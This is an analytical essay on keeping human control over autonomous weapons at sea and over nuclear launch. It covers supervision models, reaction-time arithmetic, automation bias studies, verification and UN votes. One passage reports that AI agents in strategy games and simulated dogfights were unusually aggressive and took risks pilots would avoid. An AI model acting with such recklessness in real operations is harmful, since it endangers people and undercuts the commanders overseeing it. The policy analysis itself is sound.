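An armed uncrewed boat is patrolling off a reef at 40 knots when a foreign speedboat appears 2 kilometres ahead, heading straight for it at the same speed. The speedboat's crew may be smugglers, coastguards showing off or attackers. An officer ashore is responsible for the patrol boat, and her navy could have given her control of its gun in one of three ways.

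**Approving each action.** The boat sends the officer its camera picture and a request to fire, and doesn't fire until she approves. Soldiers call this having a human in the loop. If she sees the speedboat's crew waving, she can refuse, even if the software has classified them as a threat. But she can't deal with five requests at once.

**Supervising with a veto.** The boat announces that it will fire in ten seconds and does so unless the officer stops it. She is "on the loop". She can watch several boats because she has nothing to do most of the time. However, her silence counts as consent, even if she was looking at another screen.

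**Setting limits in advance.** The officer takes no part in the encounter. Before the boat sailed, the officer's commander allowed it to shoot only at missiles and drones, only within 5 nautical miles of a certain frigate, and only until noon on Friday. The boat therefore may not fire at the speedboat. The commander made a judgment about a type of situation, without knowing that this speedboat would turn up.

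The American directive has roughly matching terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flotilla, but not all boats of a certain model. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while an operator can still intervene, and the directive classifies it as autonomous.

Tan observes that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised". Manufacturers' descriptions can be just as unclear. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against militias without human supervision. Bode recounts that the drone's maker had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the report, but afterwards said that an operator performs every mission.

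### How many seconds are left?

Two craft that are a distance *D* apart and heading straight for each other at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂ will meet after *D*/(*v*₁ + *v*₂). An operator ashore has less time than that. The link needs *l* seconds to bring her the picture and carry back her order, and she needs *r* seconds to recognise what is happening and *d* seconds to decide. The time left for the craft to carry out the order is

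*m* = *D* / (*v*₁ + *v*₂) − (*l* + *r* + *d*)

A satellite link might take 2 seconds in total, and an alert operator might need 5 seconds to recognise the situation and 5 to decide. These values are assumptions, and fairly optimistic ones. Together they use up 12 seconds:

| Encounter | Time until they meet | Time left after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft 10 km apart, each at 250 metres per second | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
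| Two boats 2 km apart, each at 40 knots | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Two boats 4 nautical miles apart, each at 15 knots | 8 minutes | 7 minutes 48 seconds |

Eight seconds may be enough time for the aircraft to turn away. At 250 metres per second, a jet in a 3g turn moves about 800 metres sideways from its original track in that time. If the operator hesitates for four of those seconds, the jet moves only about 200 metres, because halving the turning time cuts the sideways movement by about three-quarters. A remotely piloted aircraft that cannot turn as hard would move less.

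The operator has more time with the fast boats, but only if she is already watching them. If she first spends 30 seconds on another boat, she has only 7 of the 37 seconds left, and a boat at 40 knots travels about 145 metres in that time.

Detecting the other craft earlier leaves much more time to spare. If the two aircraft detect each other at 20 kilometres, the encounter lasts 40 seconds. The link and the operator still use 12 seconds, so 28 remain instead of 8. Lower speeds also add time, so a code that makes craft slow down near each other, or stay farther apart, makes them easier for people to control.

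A straight approach is also close to the worst case. Over the Black Sea, the Russian fighters made several passes at the American drone before the collision, so its crew had some warning. In an encounter like that, an operator's best chance to act may come minutes before the dangerous moment.

Running out of time to give an order also matters less for firing than for steering. The boat can hold its fire if no order arrives, but it keeps moving without a steering order, so its software has to avoid the collision on its own.

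The directive has a looser rule for some defensive weapons. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft against "materiel targets" (equipment) are exempt from this review. An uncrewed boat with a gun for shooting down drones could therefore go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process if an operator supervises the gun.

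Under the directive, a supervisor must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether a weapon meets this definition depends on the encounter as well as the weapon. An operator who needs 12 seconds to intervene can supervise a gun that warns her 20 seconds before it fires, but not one that fires 5 seconds after it detects a target.

### What if the link fails?

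Jamming affects each kind of control differently. If a boat needs an operator's approval for every shot, a rival can stop it from firing by jamming the link. If the operator only has a veto, the designers have to decide what the boat does when it loses contact with her. It can either keep firing with no human able to stop it, or hold fire, which lets the rival disarm it by jamming.

Limits set in advance are stored aboard, so they still apply during jamming, but the commander can't change them.

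A poor link may be more dangerous than no link. If the picture reaches the officer ten seconds late, the speedboat has travelled about 200 metres since the camera recorded it. She might approve a shot at a crew who have already turned away. The uncrewed boat could reduce this risk by showing the age of each picture and rejecting any approval based on an old picture.

The Department of Defense lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of weapon failure. Its directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A boat whose communications are jammed can't get that input, so it has to break off. The directive still leaves commanders some discretion, because it states that minimising failures doesn't mean reducing the risk as far as possible by never engaging a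 target.

### Does supervision catch mistakes?

Navies have supervised very fast weapons for decades. Engineers began automating air defences in the 1960s because people reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. By the late 1970s, the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun mounted on warships, could track and target these missiles automatically. Bode cites an estimate that 89 states now operate some type of air-defence system.

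Bode finds three problems for the people who supervise these systems. They have little to do for long periods and then must act very quickly. They may not understand how such a complex system reached its conclusion. And they often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to use force. She concludes that a person can be in or on the loop and still have poor control.

The first of the three Patriot errors in Iraq came on 23 March 2003, when a battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile aimed at radars. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's soldiers had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

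On 2 April, the Patriot system shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the Tornado and F/A-18 incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft. The Tornado case is especially discouraging because the soldiers had a minute to question the software, five times the 12 seconds in the calculation, but little reason to think they should.

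People also make mistakes when the machine's data is correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, and they attributed the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. Lawyers nevertheless cite the case as one of reliance on Aegis.

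The Vincennes's large screens did not show altitude, which may have contributed to the crew's mistake. The two cases call for different remedies, because the Patriot soldiers needed to question their system and the Vincennes crew needed to look at theirs more carefully.

Human judgment can also fail without an automated weapon. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

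Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. They varied how they described the advisers, for example as highly tested.

Participants with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and overconfidence also affected the results. If operators behave the same way, a short course on AI could make them worse supervisors than a long course or none at all. But the participants were members of the public in no danger, and military training might change the pattern.

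Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect the same year in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulation had to tell enemies from civilians in uncertain images, and a robot then disagreed with some of their choices at random. They changed their decision in most of these cases and became substantially less accurate. Because the robot's advice contained no information, the experiment shows how easily people defer to a machine, but it did not test how well they would work with one that is usually right.

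An operator does have good reason to trust software that is usually right. If a boat wrongly decides to fire in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, she will probably see hundreds of correct decisions before the first bad one. If *e* is the software's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that she stops, the rate of mistaken shots is

*e*(1 − *c*)

To cut that boat's rate of mistaken shots from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 100,000, the supervisor would have to catch 99% of the errors. If she catches half of them, as a tired operator might, the rate falls only to 1 in 2,000. Supervision can make a reliable weapon somewhat safer, but a navy should not count on it to make up for a weapon's unreliability.

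### How could a navy keep control real?

Despite these failures, Bode is looking for ways to strengthen human control. She leads the AutoPractices Project, which consulted 49 people with technical, military, legal and political experience about how to do so. The project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) divides what it calls "human agency" into three abilities. A person must understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, have time to deliberate and decide, and be able to act in a way that affects it.

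To control a system, an operator must understand how it could behave, have time to decide, and be able to intervene. In the aircraft encounter, she may understand the system and still run out of time. If someone jams the link, she may have minutes to think but no way to act. The Patriot soldiers had time and a working control panel, but apparently did not foresee that the software could mistake a jet for a missile.

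The toolkit's first recommendation is to set boundaries before anyone has built or bought the system. Limits on place, time and target reduce the number of decisions people have to make in seconds. For example, a commander could keep an armed boat away from ferry routes and allow it to operate for only 12 hours at a time.

Some of these limits are more reliable than others. A limit on targets depends on the same software that may be making the mistake, since a boat allowed to shoot only at drones must tell a drone from a small crewed aircraft. A limit on place depends on navigation, which a rival can disrupt with false satellite signals. A time limit needs only an accurate clock, so it is probably the hardest to defeat. Any limit becomes less useful to the state that set it if a rival learns it, because the rival can, for example, wait for a time limit to expire.

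Good interface design can help prevent mistakes like those made aboard the Vincennes. The American directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface must also show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. A designer could go further and show the evidence against a warning as prominently as the warning itself. The cruiser's crew might have hesitated if their display had read "Possible fighter, but climbing."

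The AutoPractices Project also recommends continuous training for everyone from policymakers to operators, and regular communication between them. An operator who notices that a boat misidentifies buoys as periscopes should be able to tell the engineers, who should warn other operators before the next patrol. Exercises could include false alarms so that operators practise rejecting the machine's alerts. A navy could also record how often operators catch these false alarms, and take those who approve every alert off duty for more training.

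Human control needs people, which is a problem for navies that buy uncrewed boats partly to save on crews. An officer watching ten boats can give each one an average of 6 seconds of attention per minute. Giving her only two boats raises that to 30 seconds, but the navy then needs five times as many officers. The navy could vary the number of boats per officer, with one officer for ten boats on the open ocean and one for each boat near a rival's warship.

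The evidence that these measures work is weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. The toolkit draws on surveys, interviews and workshops, so it reports what experienced people recommend but does not measure whether those recommendations reduce mistakes. It also warns that some current practices leave people with only nominal control. A navy could test the measures fairly cheaply by giving operators the same simulated encounters while varying the displays, the amount of training and the number of boats.

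Autonomous weapons may be easier to get right at sea than on land. Ramos accepts that they "may work" on the open ocean or at high altitude, where there are few civilians and little clutter to confuse sensors. But the waters around a disputed reef may be full of fishing boats. Even on an empty sea, a perfect radar track of a speedboat doesn't show whether its crew mean to attack or only to frighten.

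In peacetime, a navy could therefore let the software turn or stop the boat without permission but require a person's approval before the boat fires. If jamming cut the link to the operator, the boat could still avoid a collision but could not shoot. That is tolerable unless the boat is protecting a crewed ship.

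## Should human control be the main rule between states?

A navy can require a person's approval for every shot without telling anybody. The requirement becomes a rule between states when the navy promises it to a rival and the rival relies on it. A rival frigate captain who believes that an officer ashore controls an uncrewed boat's gun may pass closer to the boat or wait longer before firing at it. He therefore needs to know what the promise means and have some reason to believe it.

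The simplest version of this rule comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons. In its *Working Paper #2* (2018), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann call for a universal norm requiring a human decision for each use of violent force. They accept that an agreement might contain narrow exceptions, but never for attacks on people. Schwarz and Dorsey, writing in Asia Times in 2026, describe proposals under which states would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or are too unpredictable for a person to control, and strictly regulate the rest.

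### What a person adds

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre count human flexibility as an advantage of keeping people where rival forces meet. For example, a lieutenant who sees that a foreign cutter has lost its engine can let it drift over a forbidden line, regardless of her orders. Newer software might also recognise the engine failure, but the lieutenant can call her admiral for guidance.

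Human control also slows combat. Some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow, and some Americans call the same idea "hyperwar". If two boats exchange ten shots at machine speed, the fight may be over in seconds. If an operator needs 12 seconds to approve each shot, it lasts about two minutes, and either operator can end it by declining to fire. Bode lists deliberately slowing decisions among the proposed purposes of human control. But a navy that slows down alone may lose, so this benefit depends on the other side doing the same.

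If both sides keep the promise of human control, a person decides every shot. The victim's government no longer has to wonder whether software acted on its own, and the owner cannot blame it. But a real malfunction becomes harder to explain. If a boat fires because of a faulty sensor, it will look as though an officer gave the order, because its government promised that an officer always would. The two sides would therefore need a procedure for admitting faults quickly.

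Humanitarian campaigners have different reasons for wanting human control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), written with a Harvard law clinic, defends human control as a way to protect dignity, help armed forces obey the law and hold people accountable for unlawful acts. Rules on how boats behave do little to protect dignity. Even if two navies followed an agreed firing rule exactly, a machine could still kill a fishing crew it had classed as attackers. Fewer such errors would not satisfy people who think a machine should never decide whom to kill.

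Finally, diplomats could build on an existing principle. Bode describes human control as already recognised across several international initiatives, and 156 states backed a UN resolution voicing concern about autonomous weapons in November 2025. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat as acknowledging that "for many delegations the priority is human control". It also reports that the United States and China are abandoning initiatives meant to limit AI in warfare. The principle therefore has many supporters, but the states whose boats are most likely to encounter each other are among the least willing to be bound by it.

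### Can a rival tell that a person decided?

A rival cannot see whether a person is steering a system or whether a person decided to fire. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) reports the common objection that no state would let inspectors examine its weapons' software. Even clearly written software can be hard to interpret, and a state could disguise its code.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts arms control for AI with nuclear arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a class of land-based missiles, inspectors used a radiation detector to distinguish missile types by the neutrons they emitted. Experts on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent instrument. Researchers are learning to trace how a neural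 network reaches its outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method would show only what the software could do, not whether a person made a particular decision, which is what the rival state wants to know.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) replies that secure records can help prove that a person controlled an attack. For example, each time an operator approved a shot, the system could store the picture she saw, the time and her order. The navy could hash these records, as it could a boat's navigation log, so that any later change could be detected, and release them to an investigator after a disputed attack. The investigator would not need the targeting software, which answers much of the objection about inspections.

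It works less well as reassurance before anything has happened. In peacetime an armed boat may patrol for years without firing, so there would be no attacks to investigate. Navies could also record when an operator refused a request to fire, but they might be reluctant to show a rival how close their boats had come to firing. A record of an approval also does not show that the operator thought about the decision.

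A state can also abandon human control very quickly. Bode finds that many loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find something to attack, appear to have a latent ability to strike without a person's approval, although their makers describe them as under human control. A state with these drones might need only to change a setting to use that ability, whereas a state that breaks a limit on missiles has to build them, which takes months and leaves traces. Even a recent record of human control is therefore weak evidence that a state will maintain it.

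### What exactly would a state be promising?

Three navies could all promise human control but mean different things by it. One might mean that a person approves each shot, another that a person can veto a shot, and the third that people set limits before the boat sails. Even if all three kept their promises, the first would think the third was cheating.

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, describes a dozen years of international efforts as a series of widening circles. He proposes "mindful human control", which emphasizes the role of the human mind in any lethal decision. That is a sensible aim for training operators, but a rival state would find it even harder to observe an operator's thinking than to observe a control panel.

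In another ICRAC paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single strict standard for all weapons would be a mistake. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea raises a different moral problem from a weapon that searches for targets in a town, so a milder form of control may be enough for the gun. They are just as critical of a Dutch approach insofar as it leaves a weapon without human restraint after deployment, especially among civilians.

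Their argument suggests a narrower promise, in which two navies could agree that, in peacetime and in a named sea, an operator must approve every shot at a crewed vessel or aircraft, but software may shoot down missiles on its own. They would not have to settle what human control means in a city or a trench. A captain could understand this rule, though it would lose some of the general principle's universal appeal.

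Governments may resist that much precision. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, recounts a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon opposed further contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The Pentagon evidently found it easier to accept its own policy, which it can revise, than a new limit set by someone else. A rival state asking for a precise promise would presumably meet at least as much resistance.

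### Why a promise that holds in peace may fail in war

An uncrewed boat that needs an operator's approval to fire cannot fire when someone jams its communications link. The 2024 CNAS report predicts that the United States and China would attack each other's communications in a war, and says that self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy would probably be "swept aside". States are also tempted to drop human approval because machines can decide faster. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly.

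The temptation is much weaker in peacetime, as a simple comparison shows. Let *j* be the chance that an enemy has cut the link when the boat needs to fire, and *v* the value of being able to fire anyway. Let *e* be the chance that unsupervised software makes a mistaken shot that a person would have stopped, and *c* the cost of that mistake. Keeping the person is better when

*e* × *c* > *j* × *v*

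The same navy with the same software can sensibly reach opposite answers in peacetime and in war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that firing without a link is worth one boat and that *e* is 1 in 1,000. In peacetime, jamming might be rare, so *j* is 10%, while a mistaken shot might start a war, so *c* is 1,000 boats. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.1, so the navy should keep its operator. In the middle of a war, *j* might be 80%, while *c* might be only ten boats because the fighting has already begun. The left side is then 0.01 and the right side is 0.8, so the navy will be strongly tempted to drop the requirement.

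A confidence-building measure has the limited purpose of preventing war. Campaigners could fairly object that a rule that applies only in peacetime would abandon civilians when they most need protection. But a state can make this easier promise now and still support a treaty on wartime weapons.

### Would human control have prevented the incidents?

The two uncrewed boats at the disputed reef were on course to collide because one turned to starboard and the other turned to stay in front of it. Attentive operators steering the boats under the same orders could have made the same turns. A promise that people will control the use of force does not establish who gives way, which frequency to call on, or what to do with a drifting boat. Most of the trouble at sea described so far, including harassment, jamming and the seizure of the American glider, involved no shots.

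Extending the promise to cover steering, so that a person had to approve every turn, would be impractical for a boat that is out of contact for days and dangerous for one about to hit something. It also would not settle which way either operator should turn.

Crewed encounters also go wrong. Trained pilots were at the controls when a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 near Hainan in 2001. But it would be unfair to judge people only by their accidents, because nobody keeps a full record of the times when a pilot backed off or a captain ignored an insult.

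Human supervision that is mostly nominal may be worse than none, because others will rely on it. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that armed forces can formally keep a human in the loop while automation bias, opaque software and political pressure undermine oversight. Bode adds that the problem can start well before anyone fires. When AI sorts intelligence and suggests targets, the person who approves an attack chooses from options that software has already shaped.

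A promise of human control can falsely reassure a rival state. Its captain may come closer to an armed boat than he would if he knew that the boat's operator approved whatever the software suggested. States could promise minimum conditions, such as one operator for each armed boat near a foreign warship. But a rival could not easily check that either, so its captains would be wise to keep their distance even with such a promise.

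### Could software be more restrained than people?

Some writers think autonomous weapons could make war less likely or less cruel. Ronald Arkin, whom Leys cites, is the main advocate of the view that engineers could eventually program such weapons to follow the law scrupulously. The 2024 CNAS report mentions possible benefits such as less emotional decisions, better accuracy and fewer deaths, and says some observers think refusing to use such weapons might conflict with humanitarian law. Leys argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons in a crisis could improve compliance with the law on starting wars and prevent unintended escalation.

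Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that algorithms might reduce the deadly mistakes people make when they are tired, angry or badly trained. He also warns of a "trust gap", in which people trust a technology less than it deserves. In a survey almost a decade ago, soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. This kind of preference may explain some of the demand for human control.

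Three objections seem important. First, software is only as restrained as its owner wants. Second, according to the 2021 CNAS paper, AI agents showed superhuman aggressiveness in computer strategy games, and agents in simulated dogfights took risks that pilots would avoid because the agents had less to lose. Third, a government could reprogram a patient boat to be aggressive within a month without changing how it looks.

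Even an autonomous system designed to hold fire, such as a boat that may shoot only after being attacked, could mistake something harmless for an attack. Such systems might also make governments more willing to go to war. China told the UN expert group in 2018 that autonomous weapons would lower the cost of war and make it more frequent.

The other objection is moral. The DILEMA project's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2023) accepts that AI can help people make better and more lawful decisions, but holds that some decisions require human judgement for legal or moral reasons and should not be delegated to a machine. It also proposes judging the decisions that people and machines make together instead of comparing the performance of people with that of machines.

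Navies can have much of the promised restraint while leaving the decision to kill to a person. A boat's software could block a shot when it detects an airliner's transponder, and a person would still have to approve any shot at a crewed target. This would guard against both an angry operator and a software error. Requiring approval sacrifices speed, which matters for shooting down missiles but much less for deciding what to do about a speedboat.

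### Why nuclear launch is different

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning system signalled an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Oko did not use machine learning, but Horowitz thinks AI could make a similar episode more dangerous. Engineers would have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no record of real ones. A military that trusted the software might then remove its watch officers, or an officer in Petrov's position might trust it more than his own judgement.

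Under the proposed rule, only a person may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. France, Britain and the United States endorsed human control in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did so in 2024. A state loses very little by keeping this promise, even if another state breaks it. If Russia secretly built an automatic trigger, the United States would face a greater risk of accidental attack, but giving up human control of its own weapons would not reduce that risk. Horowitz and Scharre add that most states would sign only if the rule already matched their practice.

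SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states and experts broadly agree on keeping human control over nuclear decisions but differ over how to approach it. If the rule covers only the launch order, a president could still order a launch because of a warning that only software had checked. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. A promise between states should probably include the word "informing" or something similar.

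**Automated retaliation.** Some states may want a machine to retaliate if an enemy kills their leaders before they can order a strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this situation, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, when Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. If so, some people remained in the launch chain, and Moscow could have claimed that humans were in control.

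The argument for such a system is that it lets leaders wait. Suppose a leader receives a warning of attack and thinks it is real with probability *q*. Launching on a false alarm would do harm *f*, while waiting through a real attack would cost *w*, because the enemy might destroy the missiles or the people who can order their use. Launching looks better to the leader when

*q* > *f* / (*f* + *w*)

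If *w* is as large as *f*, the leader launches once the warning seems more than 50% likely to be real. If assured retaliation cuts *w* to a ninth of *f*, the leader waits until it seems more than 90% likely. Banning automated retaliation could therefore make a hasty first strike more likely, as Horowitz and Scharre concede.

However, the calculation depends on assured retaliation, and a machine is only one way to provide it. Missile submarines at sea, or officers in several places with authority to act if the capital is destroyed, can also reduce *w*. An automated system adds a risk that the formula leaves out, because it may misclassify an earthquake or a failed cable as an attack. A secret system may calm the state's own leaders, but it cannot deter anyone else.

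Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their forces would survive a first strike. Less secure states, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation and less willing to sign a commitment to human control. Autocratic rulers might also want to use automation to remove officers who could disobey a launch order, the kind of officer who prevented a launch in 1962. Yet even insecure states have reasons to keep a person in charge, because leaders dislike limiting their own options and military officers want control over their most destructive weapons.

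AI can put pressure on human control by reducing the time a person has to decide. SIPRI warns that non-nuclear weapons using AI could threaten nuclear command systems and push a state towards launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive. A person would still decide, but within minutes. Horowitz sees a benefit in using AI for early warning, if it is reliable, because faster detection could give back some of that time. A useful agreement would therefore protect the person's time to decide as well as her authority, perhaps by including a promise not to interfere with command networks.

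**Nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.** The 2021 CNAS paper also suggests banning nuclear weapons from uncrewed submarines, bombers and other craft that are meant to return. The ban would not affect missiles, bombs or torpedoes, which already travel to their targets without a crew. On a crewed bomber, people have physical control of the weapon even if the software fails or someone hacks the radio link. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded America's nuclear bombers, said he liked "the man in the loop" for the new B-21.

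The argument against the ban is that an uncrewed submarine could stay at sea for years, which might reassure a country with few nuclear weapons that some would survive an attack. Horowitz accepts that this could add to stability but thinks most states would not risk weaker control over the weapons. Russian sources have discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced an underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear warhead.

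A ban on craft that return might not cover Poseidon, which Horowitz calls more a torpedo than a platform. But in theory Poseidon could wait near an enemy's coast for years, raising much the same worries about accidents and lost contact as an uncrewed submarine. Negotiators could cover it by also banning any uncrewed nuclear weapon that waits more than, say, a day between launch and attack.

This ban would be easier to verify than other rules on autonomy, because a warhead is a physical object that instruments can detect. The crew of a passing frigate cannot tell whether an uncrewed submarine carries one, but inspectors in port might be able to by measuring neutrons, as they did with missiles. They would need to get close, which navies would dislike. States could also sign before anyone has much to give up, since Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country in 2021 that had deployed such a craft.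 The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges the American and Chinese presidents to begin talks on rules of the road for AI in nuclear weapons, and these two rules would be reasonable subjects for those talks.

### Three designs for an agreement

For non-nuclear weapons, states could promise human control, agree on how the systems should behave, or do both. Suppose a frigate fires a warning shot across the bow of an armed uncrewed boat.

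If human control is the only rule, an operator decides whether the boat shoots back. She probably recognises a warning shot and holds fire. But the frigate's captain doesn't know whether the boat will turn, stop or keep coming, and the operator doesn't know how to call him. If the captain jams the boat's link to the operator, he can't know what the boat will do next.

With behaviour rules alone, the boat responds to a warning shot by turning away and transmitting an agreed signal. It does not fire, because under the rules a warning shot is not an attack. The captain knows this in advance. But if his gunner aims badly and hits the boat, the boat's software may lawfully return fire and kill sailors before anyone ashore knows about the mistake.

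When both rules apply, an autonomous boat turns and signals in the agreed way, and needs its operator's approval before it fires at a crewed ship. If a shell hits the boat by accident, the operator can ask the ship's captain what happened. If the boat loses its link to the operator, it withdraws without firing.

| | Human control alone | Behaviour rules alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Low for movement; firing depends on the operator | High where the rules fit the situation | High for movement; firing depends on the operator within agreed limits |
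| Verifiability | Poor; secure records help after an attack | Good for movement and signals; poor for firing rules | Good for movement and signals; records help after an attack |
| Incentive to cheat | Weak in peacetime, strong when jamming or war begins | Weak for most signals; stronger in disputed waters or where a first shot pays | Both sets of incentives, plus a reason to jam armed boats |
| Moral acceptability | High if the operator has time and knowledge | Low for those who reject killing by machine | High in peacetime; incomplete for those who want the same rule in war |

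The combined design is the best of the three for peacetime encounters, but it gives negotiators more to argue about and needs an exception that lets a boat defending a crewed ship shoot down missiles when its link fails. A government that cares only about preventing collisions might reasonably start with the behaviour rules, because it can check compliance with them and they do not require agreement on what control means.

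The two sets of rules can also conflict. An operator may think that a turn required by the code would take her boat into a crowd of swimmers, or that she will lose the boat if she obeys the rule against firing. The code could let her make the boat more cautious than the rules require, but not more aggressive. She could then depart from a steering rule to avoid immediate danger, as the COLREGs already allow, but could not fire earlier than the rules permit.

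States may be wise to put the two promises in separate documents. A dispute about whether an operator was watching could last for months, because neither side could prove its case. If a single agreement contained both promises, an angry government might suspend all of it. With separate texts, the two navies could keep arguing about the operator while their boats followed the same steering rules.

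## What have states agreed, and how could they agree on more?

By December 2026, governments had endorsed principles for military AI in declarations, at summits, in UN votes and in statements by their leaders. None of these texts contains a rule on what an uncrewed boat should do when it meets a rival's. The closest equivalents are still the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) and the US-China understandings of 2014 and 2015, whose drafters had crewed ships and aircraft in mind.

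### Declarations and summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree to review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems thoroughly and train the people who operate them. They also agree to build in a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, which could help if a fault sends a patrol boat the wrong way. But each state carries out these measures at home, and none requires it to signal to a rival's ship or keep a certain distance from it.

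The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was held in The Hague in February 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its "call to action". About 60 states endorsed a longer "blueprint" at the Seoul summit in September 2024, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing document, but the United States and China did not. The United States probably declined to sign more because of a change of president than because of the wording. All three documents set out general principles but no rules for encounters involving autonomous systems.

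In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point, so each government can quote the other's published version back to it. The leaders also spoke of developing military AI prudently. Neither statement affects how ships or aircraft behave near each other.

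### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show governments' positions. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 164 states voted for the first resolution in committee, five voted against and eight abstained. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General for a report.

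The UN General Assembly came closer to the subject of encounters in December 2024, when 166 states voted for a second resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) quotes a passage from it that lists "miscalculations" and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers of autonomous weapons. The Assembly repeated the warning about escalation in its 2025 resolution. Most governments therefore accept in principle that these weapons could escalate a conflict. Their remedy in 2024 was to hold a round of open consultations in New York, and they did not set specific rules such as a passing distance or a radio frequency.

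In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved draft resolution L.37 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The draft calls on states to negotiate additional rules on autonomous weapons in armed conflict. AllAfrica lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, so its position has hardened, although the 2026 draft also asked for much more than the report requested in 2023.

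Two other resolutions, adopted in December 2025, deal with military AI more broadly, but neither contains a rule for encounters. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for the resolution on AI in the military domain. The practical result of that resolution was a series of informal exchanges among governments in Geneva. The other resolution, on AI in nuclear command, passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems.

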